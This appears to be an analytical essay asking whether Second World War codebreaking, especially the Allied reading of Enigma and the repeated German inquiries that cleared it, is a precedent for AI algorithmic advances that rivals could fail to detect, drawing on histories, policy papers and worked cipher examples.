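# Secret codebreaking as a precedent for undetected AI breakthroughs

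## The argument from codebreaking and the ideas it uses

Cryptanalysis is the work of reading enciphered messages, or finding weaknesses in a cipher, without having the secret key. During the Second World War, Polish, British and American cryptanalysts read a large share of German and Japanese secret traffic, while the German and Japanese services continued to trust their ciphers. Ultra was the British name for intelligence from high-grade Axis ciphers, above all the German Enigma machine, and Magic was the American name for intelligence from Japanese diplomatic ciphers. Very few people outside the secret services knew of Ultra before 1974.

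Some writers on AI policy have a similar worry. AI systems improve partly because developers use more computing power, which takes large buildings full of chips, and partly because developers find better methods, which is known as algorithmic progress. A better method, like a way into a cipher, is an idea and may not be visible from outside. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, come close to drawing this parallel explicitly. They write that advances made in a small datacentre may be "essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside", and they take one of their examples of a technological secret from cryptography. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography (which lets two parties communicate secretly without first sharing a key) and kept it secret for years before it appeared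 in the open literature.

### How a cipher breaks

A cipher is a method for turning readable text into unreadable text and back. Its security depends mainly on the key, a secret setting that the sender and receiver share and change often, because an enemy may capture a machine or manual and learn the method.

A toy cipher moves each letter forward in the alphabet by the amounts in a repeating key of three numbers. With the key 3-1-4, the place name ROSENOW becomes UPWHOSZ. R moves three places to U, O moves one place to P, S moves four places to W, and then the key starts again. Someone who intercepts UPWHOSZ and knows the method still faces 26 × 26 × 26, or 17,576, possible keys, and trying them all by hand is a lot of work.

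A codebreaker can shorten the search for a key by testing keys against a crib, which is a guessed piece of the plain text. Suppose she suspects that the message mentions Rosenow. Subtracting her guess from the cipher text, letter by letter, gives the shifts 3, 1, 4, 3, 1, 4, 3. The pattern 3, 1, 4 repeats, which a wrong guess would almost never produce (HAMBURG, also seven letters, gives 13, 15, 10, 6, 20, 1, 19), so she has both the place name and the key. She can now read everything else sent on that key, including messages she had no guess about. Each message she turns back into readable text is called a decrypt.

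Enigma was a far harder cipher, but cribs worked against it too. The machine changed its substitution with every letter typed, and its manufacturer boasted of more than 15 million million possible substitutions for each letter, according to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, a history of why the Germans failed to see that Enigma was insecure. The codebreakers built the bombe, an electromechanical device that ran through possible settings until it found one that fitted the crib. They had plenty of cribs because different arms of the German forces sometimes sent the same message word for word in several keys. The technique still works. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, relays an account of an OpenAI model that was given a web page of unbroken wartime messages. The model chose a promising one, settled on the repeated place name ROSENOW ROSENOW as its crib,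 wrote its own software versions of the Enigma and the bombe, and found the key and the text.

A codebreaking service has to hide both its method and the fact that it has broken a cipher. Revealing the fact alone can do all the damage, because a user who learns that a cipher has been broken can change it without knowing how it was broken. The best-documented early example concerns Room 40, the British Admiralty's codebreaking office in the First World War. In 1925 its former patron, the retired admiral Reginald Hall, let an American lawyer named Amos Peaslee go through more than 10,000 of its decrypts. Peaslee was looking for proof that Germany had ordered the 1916 Black Tom explosion and other sabotage in the United States. He took away copies of 264 decrypts, and in 1927 he gave them to the German government in the course of a lawsuit. Their dates and addresses showed which German links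 the British had read, though the decrypts did not explain how the codes had been broken.

NSA's *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960), a secret paper that the American signals intelligence agency released in 2012, attributes improvements in German ciphers to this episode. Within weeks, the German army and foreign ministry began urgent programmes to strengthen their ciphers. According to the paper, the direct results included a version of Enigma with a plugboard, which added a further layer of letter swaps, and much greater use of one-time pads (keys as long as the message, used once and then destroyed). This account calls for some caution because the paper also argues for keeping old decrypts classified, and because the German navy had already adopted Enigma in 1926. The leak may therefore explain why the Germans strengthened the machine, but not why they first adopted it.

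### From Room 40 to 2026

According to GCHQ, Room 40 was producing decrypts by the end of 1914 with the help of a codebook from the German cruiser *Magdeburg*. Its best-known decrypt is the Zimmermann Telegram of January 1917. *Room 40* (Czak, 2019) describes the telegram as a German Foreign Office proposal for an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the war. Polish cryptanalysts were reading Enigma by 1933, according to the Australian War Memorial, and shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, began using its first bombes in 1940 and by 1945 had broken more than 200 separate networks of Enigma keys, many only intermittently. American codebreakers meanwhile read Purple, the main Japanese diplomatic cipher, and parts of JN-25, a Japanese naval code. After the war, American and British codebreakers worked on Soviet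 telegrams in a long effort called Venona, and GCHQ and the NSA secretly researched new kinds of cipher. The British government acknowledged Ultra in 1974. In December 2026 the NSA urged agencies and businesses to upgrade their encryption immediately, after AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

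### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument from this history to AI runs as follows.

1. The great advances in codebreaking were mainly intellectual.
2. They gave the side that made them a large advantage.
3. The rivals did not notice for years.
4. An AI advance made of algorithms resembles those advances in the relevant ways.
5. So such an advance could arrive without strategic warning, that is, without notice early enough for a rival to respond.

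How much of the codebreakers' success was intellectual depends on what one counts. Ratcliff calls the defeat of Enigma "first a feat of mathematical and cryptanalytic brilliance", and the Poles worked out the machine's internal wiring from intercepted signals. But they also had key documents from a spy, and the later work took machines, a vast card index and a large staff. Ratcliff thinks organisation mattered more than technology. Enigma and the codebreaking factories that grew up around it are therefore the cases to examine to see how much ideas achieved by themselves. Venona is also relevant, as are the secret discoveries in cryptography, which involved far less machinery and so make the role of ideas easier to see.

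Estimates of the advantage from codebreaking vary widely. *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret* (Deutsch 1977) contrasts Winston Churchill, who credited the head of the secret service with winning the war, with David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, who called intelligence a "secondary factor". Kahn argued that the Allies won through manpower, industry and better leadership, and that Ultra became useful once they had the power to exploit it. The Atlantic convoys are the best test, because good records survive of both the decrypts and the sinkings. *Enigma* (Oehlen 2025), an economist's study of those records, finds that U-boat sinkings of Allied ships fell by 80 percent in the days following the U-boats' position reports. This effect is very large but local, and it does not settle how much Ultra contributed to the war as a whole. The breaking of the Japanese codes Purple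 and JN-25 in the Pacific war offers a second test.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes a point similar to Kahn's about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. It argues that a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable.

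Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's signals intelligence service, provides the most striking evidence that rivals failed to notice. In 1970, 25 years after the defeat, he wrote that the Allies had not read German naval ciphers regularly and could not have. The French officer Gustave Bertrand told much of the story in a 1973 book, and Deutsch marvels at how little stir even that caused in Britain and America. The relevant cases are the German inquiries into Enigma, the warnings that Japan dismissed, and the Atlantic, where the German navy shut the Allies out of U-boat traffic for most of 1942 by changing its machine. A further check on this premise is to ask which cases such a list leaves out, including breaks that are still secret and breaks that the victim spotted at once.

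The argument depends most on the step from codebreaking to AI, which is also the step that rests least on history. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published by the research organisation RAND, that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They describe some of these methods, such as a subtle training trick, as "virtually invisible" to outsiders, and others as easy to notice and reverse-engineer. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which looks at how governments could tell whether a country was secretly doing AI research, Scher (2026) cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models took less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, an amount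 he calls effectively undetectable. But he also notes that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer who wants to be sure of an idea has to test it at a scale that is easier to detect. Codebreaking has no exact equivalent of that step, because a readable message proves that the cipher has been broken. The weaknesses that AI models found in internet cryptography in 2026 are an unusual test of the resemblance, because they are cryptanalytic discoveries made by AI. Beyond that case, the resemblance has to be judged by directly comparing what it takes to read a rival's messages with what it takes to build and use an AI system.

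Several writers have reached a similar conclusion without using Bletchley Park as an example. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) responds to the proposal that states should deter one another from racing to superhuman AI by threatening sabotage. It objects that a state watching chips and datacentres could miss a new algorithm or architecture, and gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025. (DeepSeek itself ended any secrecy by choosing to release the model.) Another essay, *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, argues that an AI company could conceal even an intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast progress driven by AI systems doing AI research, because a large project is much easier to keep secret when its workforce is made up of AIs.

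Warning matters because it affects whether the state that is behind attacks. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond, and that uncertainty about a rival's imminent advantage makes preventive war attractive.

The "could" in the conclusion may mean only that an advance without warning is possible, in which case a single good precedent would be almost enough to support it. It may also mean that such an advance is likely enough to plan around, which would require the precedents to be typical and codebreaking to closely resemble AI.

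### What "traceless" means

An advantage is traceless if a rival does not, in practice, learn of it from anything it leaves behind. The term applies to a particular rival over a particular period, because one government may know of an advantage while another does not. Ultra, for example, left clues, and Ratcliff says the Germans missed many of them. It was traceless to Germany during the war because nobody there drew the right conclusion from them.

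One of the four ways a rival can learn of an advantage is by seeing the facilities and staff behind it. Codebreaking on the scale of Bletchley Park needed buildings, machines and people, any of which a spy or a reconnaissance aircraft might notice. Scher observes that datacentres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with much of a physical footprint.

A rival can also see the effects of active use, which means gaining from knowledge by an action the rival can observe, such as sinking a convoy. Passive use means gaining from knowledge without such an action, for example by reading a message about the convoy. Defense.info's *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age* explains that any Allied success that the Germans detected or suspected could trigger countermeasures. Allied commanders could therefore act on Ultra only if they had a second source as a cover story, such as a prisoner's interrogation.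 Too much caution had hurt the British in the previous war. GCHQ's own history suggests that the Battle of Jutland in 1916 might have been a decisive British victory if the commanders at sea had known what Room 40 knew.

Secrets also escape through spies and leaks. Peaslee's copies are an example of a leak, and it took only one lawyer with a letter of introduction. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked twenty specialists how AI methods might escape from a company. The specialists rated human intelligence (getting secrets through people) as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even the weakest. Some of the most valuable methods are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

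Finally, a rival can attack its own cipher as an enemy would. If the attack succeeds, it can assume that others may have broken the cipher too. This requires no information from the other side. German investigators examined Enigma several times during the war and declared it secure each time. The closest parallel in AI is rediscovery, when a second laboratory finds the same method independently and realises that a competitor may already have it.

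### Three durations

There are at least three ways to measure how long a codebreaking success stayed secret, and their results can differ by decades. All three start from the first successful break. One ends when the victim believes in the break firmly enough to act, another when any other rival knows of it, and the third when the public does.

For Room 40, the count of years starts in 1914. German diplomats brought new ciphers to the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, and the British could not break them. NSA's paper attributes the new ciphers to the publicity around the Zimmermann Telegram, so Germany was acting on at least a suspicion that its codes had been broken within five years. The public began to hear about Room 40 in November 1925, after eleven years, and documentary proof reached Berlin in 1927, after thirteen.

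With Enigma, by contrast, the public waited about forty-one years after the Polish success of 1933, and the German government that relied on the machine fell in 1945 without ever finding out. The Soviet Union was also a relevant rival, as an ally against Germany that soon afterwards became an opponent. Kahn claimed as early as 1967 that the Soviets had been solving Enigma messages by 1942. Strategic warning depends on when a rival government finds out, and the public date is a poor guide to that, because a government can know decades before any historian does and a defeated one may never know.

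## Enigma and the German inquiries that cleared it

Germany had several good chances to learn that its enemies were reading Enigma. In late 1939 German officers in Poland found decrypts of German messages, and in August 1943 the navy received a report that the Americans were reading every order to the U-boats. German investigators looked into both, and Germany kept using the machine. The investigators trusted it partly because of a correct calculation of how many keys it had.

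### How Enigma enciphers a letter

An Enigma machine looked like a portable typewriter with 26 lettered lamps in place of the paper. When the operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard and three rotors to a reflector, then back through the rotors and plugboard by a different path to one of the lamps. Each rotor was a wheel whose internal wiring exchanged every letter for another. The operator joined ten pairs of letters on the plugboard with cables, which swapped those letters on the way in and out. One rotor moved a step at every key press and the other two moved less often, so pressing the same key repeatedly lit different lamps.

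The reflector made the machine convenient. If A lit B at some setting, then B lit A, so the receiver could decipher a message by typing the cipher text into a machine with the same settings. But the reflector also meant that no letter could light its own lamp. A codebreaker could slide a crib, a guessed piece of the original message, along the cipher text and reject every position where any letter matched the one it lined up with. With a crib of 25 letters, this rules out about 62 percent of the wrong positions. Thimbleby (2015), in *Human factors and missed solutions to Enigma design weaknesses*, argues that the designers could have avoided both properties cheaply by adding a switch between enciphering and deciphering, but never noticed the problem.

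The key had three main parts:

- The operator chose three rotors from a box of five and put them in order, which he could do in 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways.
- He turned each rotor to one of 26 starting positions, which gives 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 possibilities.
- He plugged ten pairs of letters and left six letters alone. The number of ways to do this is 26! / (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰), or about 1.5 × 10¹⁴.

Multiplied together, these give about 1.6 × 10²⁰ keys. This count leaves out the settings of the rotors' adjustable rings, which codebreakers could work out after the rest. Testing every key at one per second would take about five trillion years.

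### How the Poles and the British got round the plugboard

In 1932 the Polish cipher bureau hired three mathematicians, Marian Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski, to work on Enigma. Within a few months Rejewski spotted a weakness in the way operators told each other the starting position of a message. The operator picked three letters as the position and typed them twice, with his machine at a basic setting that the whole network shared. *Case ‘Wicher’* (2014), an article based on the German army codebreakers' war diary, gives the example of an operator who picks WJS, types it twice, gets HCE VKR, and sends those six letters at the head of his message. H and V therefore both stand for W, enciphered three steps apart.

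A codebreaker with enough messages on the same settings can list which fourth letter goes with each first letter. H goes with V, and if V goes with M and M goes with H, the three letters form a closed chain. The plugboard only relabels letters, so it affects which letters appear in a chain but not the chain's length, which depends on the rotors alone. Enigma had only three rotors at the time, so 6 × 17,576 = 105,456 rotor settings could have produced the pattern. The Poles could solve the plugboard afterwards as a separate and much easier problem.

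The Germans changed their procedures several times in the 1930s, and the Poles usually adapted. But in December 1938 the Germans issued two more rotors, which raised the number of possible rotor orders from six to 60, and the Polish bureau did not have the resources to keep up. It explained its methods to the British and French the following July. Then in May 1940 the German army and air force largely stopped typing the starting position twice, which defeated the Polish method.

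The British attack with cribs and the bombe also avoided the plugboard. Suppose a crib, written under the cipher text, pairs A with B at one position, B with C at another and C with A at a third. The codebreaker does not know which letter the plugboard swaps with A, so she guesses K. At a given rotor setting, the rotors and reflector turn K into some other letter, which must be B's partner on the plugboard. In the same way, the second pairing gives C's partner, and the third gives A's partner again. If the result is not K, the guess was wrong. If all 26 guesses fail, the rotor setting is wrong, however the operator had set the plugboard.

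One loop like this lets many wrong settings through by chance. Four loops that share a letter would leave about 60 false alarms, few enough to check individually. The bombe had about 1.05 million rotor settings to test (60 × 17,576). Testing one per second would take twelve days, but the bombe was much faster.

German analysts who reasoned from the larger number concluded that nobody could try so many keys, so nobody could read the traffic. Ratcliff (2003), in *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, traces their mistaken confidence to such statistics and to neglect of the practical mathematics of cipher machines. The reasoning is sound if the enemy has to try whole keys, but the plugboard accounts for most of the 1.6 × 10²⁰, so an enemy who can test the rotors separately has far fewer settings to try.

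Two of the Germans' own improvements show how misleading the count of keys could be. In 1940 they raised the number of plugged pairs from six to ten, according to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a top-secret American article that the NSA released in 2007. This multiplied the number of keys by about 1,500 but added no rotor settings for a crib test to try. The extra rotors of 1938 multiplied the number of keys by only ten, but they stopped the Poles.

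### The evidence from Poland

The staff of the Polish cipher bureau escaped before the Germans reached their offices near Warsaw in September 1939, but they left some papers behind. German investigators found decrypts of German messages, signs of an unusually secret section, and records of very large salaries for two mathematics students from Poznań. They also caught a group of Polish cryptanalysts in Czechoslovakia with more documents. The prisoners maintained that they had broken Enigma but gave no details of how. The Germans called the affair *Der Fall Wicher*, the Wicher case, after the cover name of the Polish project.

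The captured documents went to a Captain Kempe at the army high command. Wilhelm Fenner, who ran cryptanalysis at the armed forces high command, was on bad terms with Kempe and never saw them. Kempe told him only that the documents made it clear that someone had broken Enigma. Fenner still would not state this as fact after the war. He thought the Poles might occasionally have read a few messages that operators had carelessly enciphered at the same setting.

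The army also asked a new cipher security group to examine the machine. Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, describe three of its first members, Carl Boehm, Hans Pietsch and Friedrich Steinberg, who apparently had no experience in cryptology. Boehm and Steinberg came from insurance companies. The three soon found the same flaw in the doubled starting position that Rejewski had found about eight years earlier.

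The Germans therefore had the decrypts and a confession, and they knew the actual weakness. But exploiting it would have taken either a special deciphering machine or a long operation on Hollerith punch-card equipment, and they doubted that the Poles had done so much work. Ratcliff recounts that the Poles had in fact built such a machine by linking several reconstructed Enigma rotors together. The Germans concluded that the Poles had read some Enigma traffic before the war but that there was no current threat.

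The army stopped doubling the starting position, but Wicher may not have been the reason. Meyer links the change to Wicher, as do Weierud and Zabell. *Case ‘Wicher’* disputes this, citing the army cryptanalyst Otto Buggisch, who told his interrogators in 1945 that the change came out of standard security studies. The air force, however, kept the old practice for one of its ciphers throughout the Norwegian campaign, which ended in June 1940, and the navy still used it in several cases until mid-1944.

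The case stayed open for years. In 1940 the Germans searched French files for signs of success against Enigma and found none. In July 1942 army and intelligence officers went to question imprisoned Polish officers, some of whom were the wrong people. In September 1943 investigators questioned another Polish officer at the Neuengamme concentration camp. In 1943 or 1944, two former section heads of the Warsaw bureau confirmed that the Poles had read part of the army's Enigma traffic for several years before the war. A sudden German change had stopped them, but the section heads could not date it or explain how the method had worked. Pietsch, who questioned them, "did not bother to get details", according to Buggisch. The Germans again concluded that the problem was in the past.

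Meyer pointed out that the Wicher case does not confirm the idea that a codebreaking service loses everything once its victim learns that a cipher has been broken. He was writing for American codebreakers, whose security rules rested on that idea. German investigators knew that a small country had broken their main cipher machine, but not how, so they were able to repair one procedure and convince themselves that this had solved the problem. Meyer still thought the Allies had been lucky, and that a few more interrogations might have ended Ultra.

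### The navy's inquiry of 1941

U-boat losses rose in 1941, and Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected that the British were reading Enigma. The high command proposed other causes, such as leaks and air reconnaissance, and cleared Enigma. *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan 1985) covers the formal review that autumn, which found no problems. According to Ratcliff, Bletchley Park had broken the navy's home waters key that August and kept reading it until the end of the war.

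*Search for Security*, a study of several surviving naval investigations, finds that the investigators used flawed methods and would not seriously consider rather obvious signs that the Allies were reading Enigma. They blamed Allied agents and, above all, Allied superiority in radar and other means of locating ships. Thimbleby sees this as confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Allied cover stories supplied plenty of such evidence.

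The navy tightened its ciphers in 1942. It gave the U-boats an Enigma with a fourth rotor and introduced a procedure called *Stichwort* (keyword) in case the enemy captured a list of keys. On a signal from headquarters, each holder of a machine opened a sealed envelope and used the letters of the word inside to alter every key on the list. *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy* (2014) reproduces a wartime example with the word DANZIG. D is the fourth letter of the alphabet, so the operator added four to the number of each rotor, and he used the other letters to shift the rings and the plugboard. An enemy who had the list but not the word would need to try 208 combinations, from eight changes of rotor order and 26 changes of plugboard.

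The navy designed this precaution against theft, the explanation it already believed. Altering the keys hindered a thief, but it did much less against a codebreaker who was finding keys from cribs, because she had to work out an unknown key either way.

### The crisis of 1943

Allied convoys kept avoiding the U-boats in January and February 1943, and Dönitz again began to doubt the security of his ciphers, according to an account on the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The evidence became much stronger in August, when Allied forces appeared at every U-boat meeting point at sea between the 3rd and the 11th. The Germans noticed this, but considered only tentatively whether the enemy had broken Enigma.

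On 10 August a message from the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, arrived via Switzerland, reporting that the Americans had for several months been deciphering the naval codes used to direct U-boats and were reading all the orders. The source was a Swiss-American secretary in a high position in the US Navy Department. Meyer reports that the Abwehr considered this agent its best in Washington. *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy* questions whether the secretary was an agent at all, and suggests that Swiss officials may have heard the story and passed it on. In either case, the report was accurate. *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of Ratcliff's book in Times Higher Education, quotes her judgement that German counterintelligence had "discovered the biggest secret of the war".

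The navy's security department decided that the Allies could not be reading its messages continuously. It accepted that they might have recovered cipher material from a sunken U-boat, so it ordered a change of settings under the keyword Andromeda. The navy eventually conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read the U-boat ciphers for a short period in 1943, but it held that they could have done so only by obtaining all the cipher material, including the keyword.

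The Germans also failed to use other clues. The armed forces high command never learned of the Washington report, which Meyer attributes to a 1940 order by Hitler restricting secrets to those who needed them. An Allied prisoner in North Africa told the Germans about a huge "park" of Hollerith punch-card machines that the two allies shared, probably a garbled reference to Bletchley Park. Nobody followed this up. Late in 1943, a German officer who had escaped in North Africa described a large American deciphering organisation that also had Hollerith machines, but the Germans could not confirm his report. German cryptographers had maintained since 1939 that an attack on Enigma would need a large punch-card operation, yet they still considered Enigma secure after these two reports of such operations.

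### Doubts in 1944

In March 1944 the Allies sank the submarine UIT-22 and the tanker *Brake* at a meeting point in the Indian Ocean, without a cover story to explain how they had known where to look. The sinkings set off another cipher crisis in the German navy, which began to introduce separate settings for individual U-boats.

That summer the navy asked a lieutenant named Hans-Joachim Frowein to study whether an enemy could break its Enigma. He knew nothing about the machine. He started with two officers and ten men, and later had only two men of any ability. Within six months he had an attack that worked on a crib of 25 letters, according to Weierud and Zabell, who cite his interrogation, though Meyer gives 50. Earlier investigators had mostly considered whether Allied behaviour proved a break, whereas Frowein attacked the machine himself. The navy gave him a medal. His recommendations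 led to some changes in the rotors, but too late to matter.

The German army's cryptographers recorded in 1944 that an attacker with extensive machinery could solve some Enigma traffic from as few as four messages enciphered at the same setting, and they judged the navy's procedures "totally inadequate". In late 1942, the air force's signals chief, General Martini, had banned sending operational orders by radio.

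Meyer argues that by 1944 the Germans were acting as if they knew the Allies were reading Enigma. They spread their traffic over many more keys, used landlines where they could, and sent the orders for the Ardennes offensive of December 1944 by courier. But they kept trusting their enciphered teleprinters, which the British were also reading. Meyer thinks this hints that someone had leaked the Enigma secret without knowing about the teleprinters. A leak is possible, but fear of traitors and captured keys would explain most of these precautions. Meyer concedes that the Germans "apparently never discovered the truth", since they did not make the simple changes that would have shut the Allies out.

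### Why the inquiries failed

Confidence in Enigma's large number of possible keys explains the early verdicts better than the late ones. Although several senior German cryptographers still believed after the war that Enigma was unbreakable, many of their colleagues knew that a large number of keys did not guarantee security. Waldemar Werther, who directed air force codebreaking on parts of the eastern front, complained that mathematicians merely calculated how many possibilities a system allowed while other people broke it.

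Other specialists saw what was wrong with Enigma. After the war, officers of TICOM, the British and American operation that rounded up German codebreakers and their papers, asked Buggisch what the weaknesses of the army's Enigma might be. He answered that the fast rotor moved too regularly and the other two moved too seldom. He thought the machine should have used more than three rotors, chosen from a set of more than five, and a reflector that the operator could rewire. The official American report on the interrogations remarked that "Dr. Buggisch was so right!" and judged that any one of these improvements could easily have stopped the Allies from reading Enigma. This is probably too generous, because the Allies eventually broke the navy's four-rotor Enigma. Buggisch was also speaking after Germany had lost, though nobody had told him that the Allies had read Enigma.

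Some of these warnings came during the war. Buggisch's colleague Heinrich Döring showed in 1942 that one of the German cipher teleprinters was easy to break, and the signals command then decided to have all new devices checked. But Buggisch said it was very hard to get anyone to act on a weakness once the specialists had found it.

A shortage of talent was not the main problem. In *Why Germany Lost the Code War*, Kahn rejects the theory that the German agencies chose codebreakers for their politics rather than their ability. Weierud and Zabell note that the wartime staff included three future presidents of the German Mathematical Society. But most of the mathematicians arrived in 1940 or later, and until 1939 no German army unit worked solely on the security of the army's communications.

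The staff were also split among six major organisations. Kempe's refusal to show Fenner the Polish papers is the clearest example of the harm this did, and *German Cryptologic Effort* describes how jealousies between departments delayed a reform in the last months of the war. But the organisations were not completely isolated. According to the army's war diary, two naval officers discussed the Wicher case with Pietsch and the Abwehr in April 1942 and wanted closer cooperation on Enigma, although Meyer believed that the navy never heard about the case.

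Separating the cryptographers from the message traffic did more damage. Walter Fricke, an astronomer who designed ciphers for the army, said that he and his colleagues had always wanted to attack German messages as they would foreign ones, but the army never gave them any. They had to judge Enigma from its design on paper, without the repeated phrases and careless habits that gave Bletchley Park its cribs.

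Weierud and Zabell suggest another explanation, which seems to fit the record best. The German military apparently could not imagine a government putting as much into codebreaking as Britain and the United States did. This explains why, from 1939 to 1944, German analysts repeatedly identified a real weakness, worked out that exploiting it would take special machinery on a large scale, and took this as a reason not to worry. Wolfgang Franz, who led the work on difficult foreign ciphers at the armed forces high command, came close to saying so in 1946, when he wrote that many systems Germans regarded as unbreakable could be solved "if serious efforts were made".

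### Spies, radar and what a suspicious loss proves

The Germans had reason to blame radar, since the Allies had good radar and used it to find U-boats. A loss is evidence of a broken cipher only to the extent that it is more likely when the cipher is broken than when it is sound.

The numbers in this example are invented. An investigator starts with a 5 percent belief that the enemy has broken the cipher, or odds of 1 to 19. Five independent suspicious losses follow. If each loss is twice as likely when the cipher is broken, each one doubles the odds, which reach 32 to 19, a probability of about 63 percent. If radar and spies explain such losses almost as well, so that each is only 1.2 times as likely when the cipher is broken, the same five losses multiply the odds by about 2.5, and the probability rises to only about 12 percent.

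An investigator could therefore reason correctly from a string of disasters and still think the cipher was probably safe. Allied cover stories lowered the ratio towards one, and German investigators lowered it further by overestimating Allied location equipment. Real losses are also not fully independent. A new type of radar could cause many of them at once, and five losses would then be weaker evidence of a broken cipher than the calculation assumes.

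The August 1943 report was a different sort of evidence, because radar could not explain it. If such a report were five times as likely when the enemy had broken the cipher as when it had not, it would raise the probability of a break from 12 percent to about 40 percent. Even a 12 percent chance would have justified a cheap repair to the machine, whatever the investigators thought was most likely, because a break could let the enemy read every order.

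### The cost of a new machine

By one estimate Germany built more than 40,000 Enigmas, so replacing them during the war would have been a huge job. Fricke recalled "a storm of protest" whenever his office asked the army to change a system. In 1942 the cryptographers warned that all the army's hand ciphers were solvable. The signals staff replied that Germany had won all its battles so far with these systems and didn't need to burden the troops with new ones.

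Cost is a weaker excuse for failing to improve Enigma itself, because the Germans had cheaper options than a new machine. The air force had developed a reflector that operators could rewire, which Buggisch later named among his improvements. The army considered it too much trouble. The air force introduced it but used it wrongly, and the Allies solved it. Another device, a rotor with adjustable notches that would have made the rotors' movement harder to predict, was ready for production in February 1943, but the authorities kept putting off the decision to order it because they still considered Enigma secure. The cost of change and the belief in Enigma's security supported each other, and nobody would pay for a repair while the inquiries kept clearing the machine.

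Meyer observes that a service generally adopts a completely new system only after a shock. The British army changed all its ciphers in 1942 after it captured a German listening unit in North Africa and learned what the enemy had been reading. The Polish papers of 1939 might have shocked Germany in the same way, but they concerned a defeated country and messages that were already old. Germany finally ordered 12,000 of the adjustable rotors after conferences between November 1944 and January 1945, at which officers worried that the military Enigma had not changed throughout the war. The rotors were nearly finished when Germany surrendered.

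## The codebreaking factories and what outsiders could see

German cryptographers correctly believed that reading Enigma would take special machinery on a large scale. The Government Code and Cypher School, the British agency that moved to Bletchley Park, had about 130 staff in 1939, according to History Hit's *The Codebreakers* (2018). By January 1945 it had 8,955, according to Smith's *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (2021), and more than half of them came from the armed forces. Smith argues that the agency had become an industrial enterprise, contrary to the popular picture of a few eccentric dons solving puzzles.

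### The scale of the operation

Bletchley Park got the messages it worked on from the Y Service, a network of stations that listened to enemy radio. The British Tabulating Machine Company, a maker of punch-card equipment, built the bombes at Letchworth, north of London. A Post Office research station in London designed Colossus, an early electronic computer used to attack German teleprinter ciphers. Colossus filled a room and read punched tape at 5,000 characters a second.

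In 1942, the United States army and navy each bought a girls' school for their codebreakers. The army moved to Arlington Hall in Virginia and the navy to Nebraska Avenue in Washington, according to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1995), an internal NSA history. *Cryptologic WAVES in World War II*, by the U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association, reports that the navy's codebreaking branch grew from about 1,000 people in December 1942 to about 3,600 in February 1944. Most of the newcomers were Waves, as the navy called its women. The National Cash Register Company built the navy's own bombes in Dayton, Ohio. *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024) describes both the British and the American machines.

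| Part of the operation | Scale | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 8,955 staff in January 1945 | Smith |
| Y Service | about 10,000 people; one station, Beaumanor, had 196 radio sets and some 1,300 operators | Smith |
| British bombes | about 210 | Wilcox |
| US Navy bombes | 121 | Wilcox |
| Colossus machines | 10, plus 26 related machines | Smith |
| Arlington Hall | 7,848 staff, and eleven army listening stations elsewhere | Johnson |
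| US Navy codebreaking branch | 3,634 staff in February 1944 | U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association |
| Dayton factory | 600 Waves and 200 sailors, besides the company's civilians | Wilcox |

The staff figures for Bletchley Park, the Y Service, Arlington Hall and the US Navy branch add up to about 30,000 people. This total is rough, because the figures come from different dates and much of Arlington Hall's work concerned Japan. It also leaves out the factory workers and the staff at the American listening stations.

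### How much of the advance was intellectual

The first Polish break of Enigma was fairly close to a purely intellectual advance, since a few mathematicians managed it with the help of a spy's documents. Keeping up with German changes to the machine was harder. When the Germans added two rotors in 1938, Rejewski worked out their wiring, so the Poles understood Enigma as well as before, but their bureau could not manage the tenfold increase in machinery they now needed.

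Britain had similar trouble in 1942. A U-boat had sent the same message twice, once with a fourth rotor in its Enigma and once without. Bletchley Park used this mistake to work out the new rotor's wiring before the U-boats officially adopted it. But it still could not read their traffic for most of the year, partly because its bombes could search only three-rotor settings.

Staff were scarce too. In October 1941 four leading codebreakers bypassed their managers and wrote to Churchill. In the letter, which appears in The National Archives' *Record revealed*, they politely called themselves well supplied with bombes, although Bletchley Park had had as few as six that summer. They complained that for lack of staff the work "is being held up, and in some cases is not being done at all". As late as July 1944 Gordon Welchman, a Cambridge mathematician who by then ran the machine side of Bletchley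 Park, wrote that its machinery had "only just been adequate".

Ideas could also reduce the need for machinery. Welchman had noticed early in the war that a plugboard cable works in both directions, so if A swaps with E, E swaps with A. He designed a board of diagonal wires that let the bombe make this deduction automatically. According to Wilcox, the board helped cut the number of settings analysts had to check from thousands to a few.

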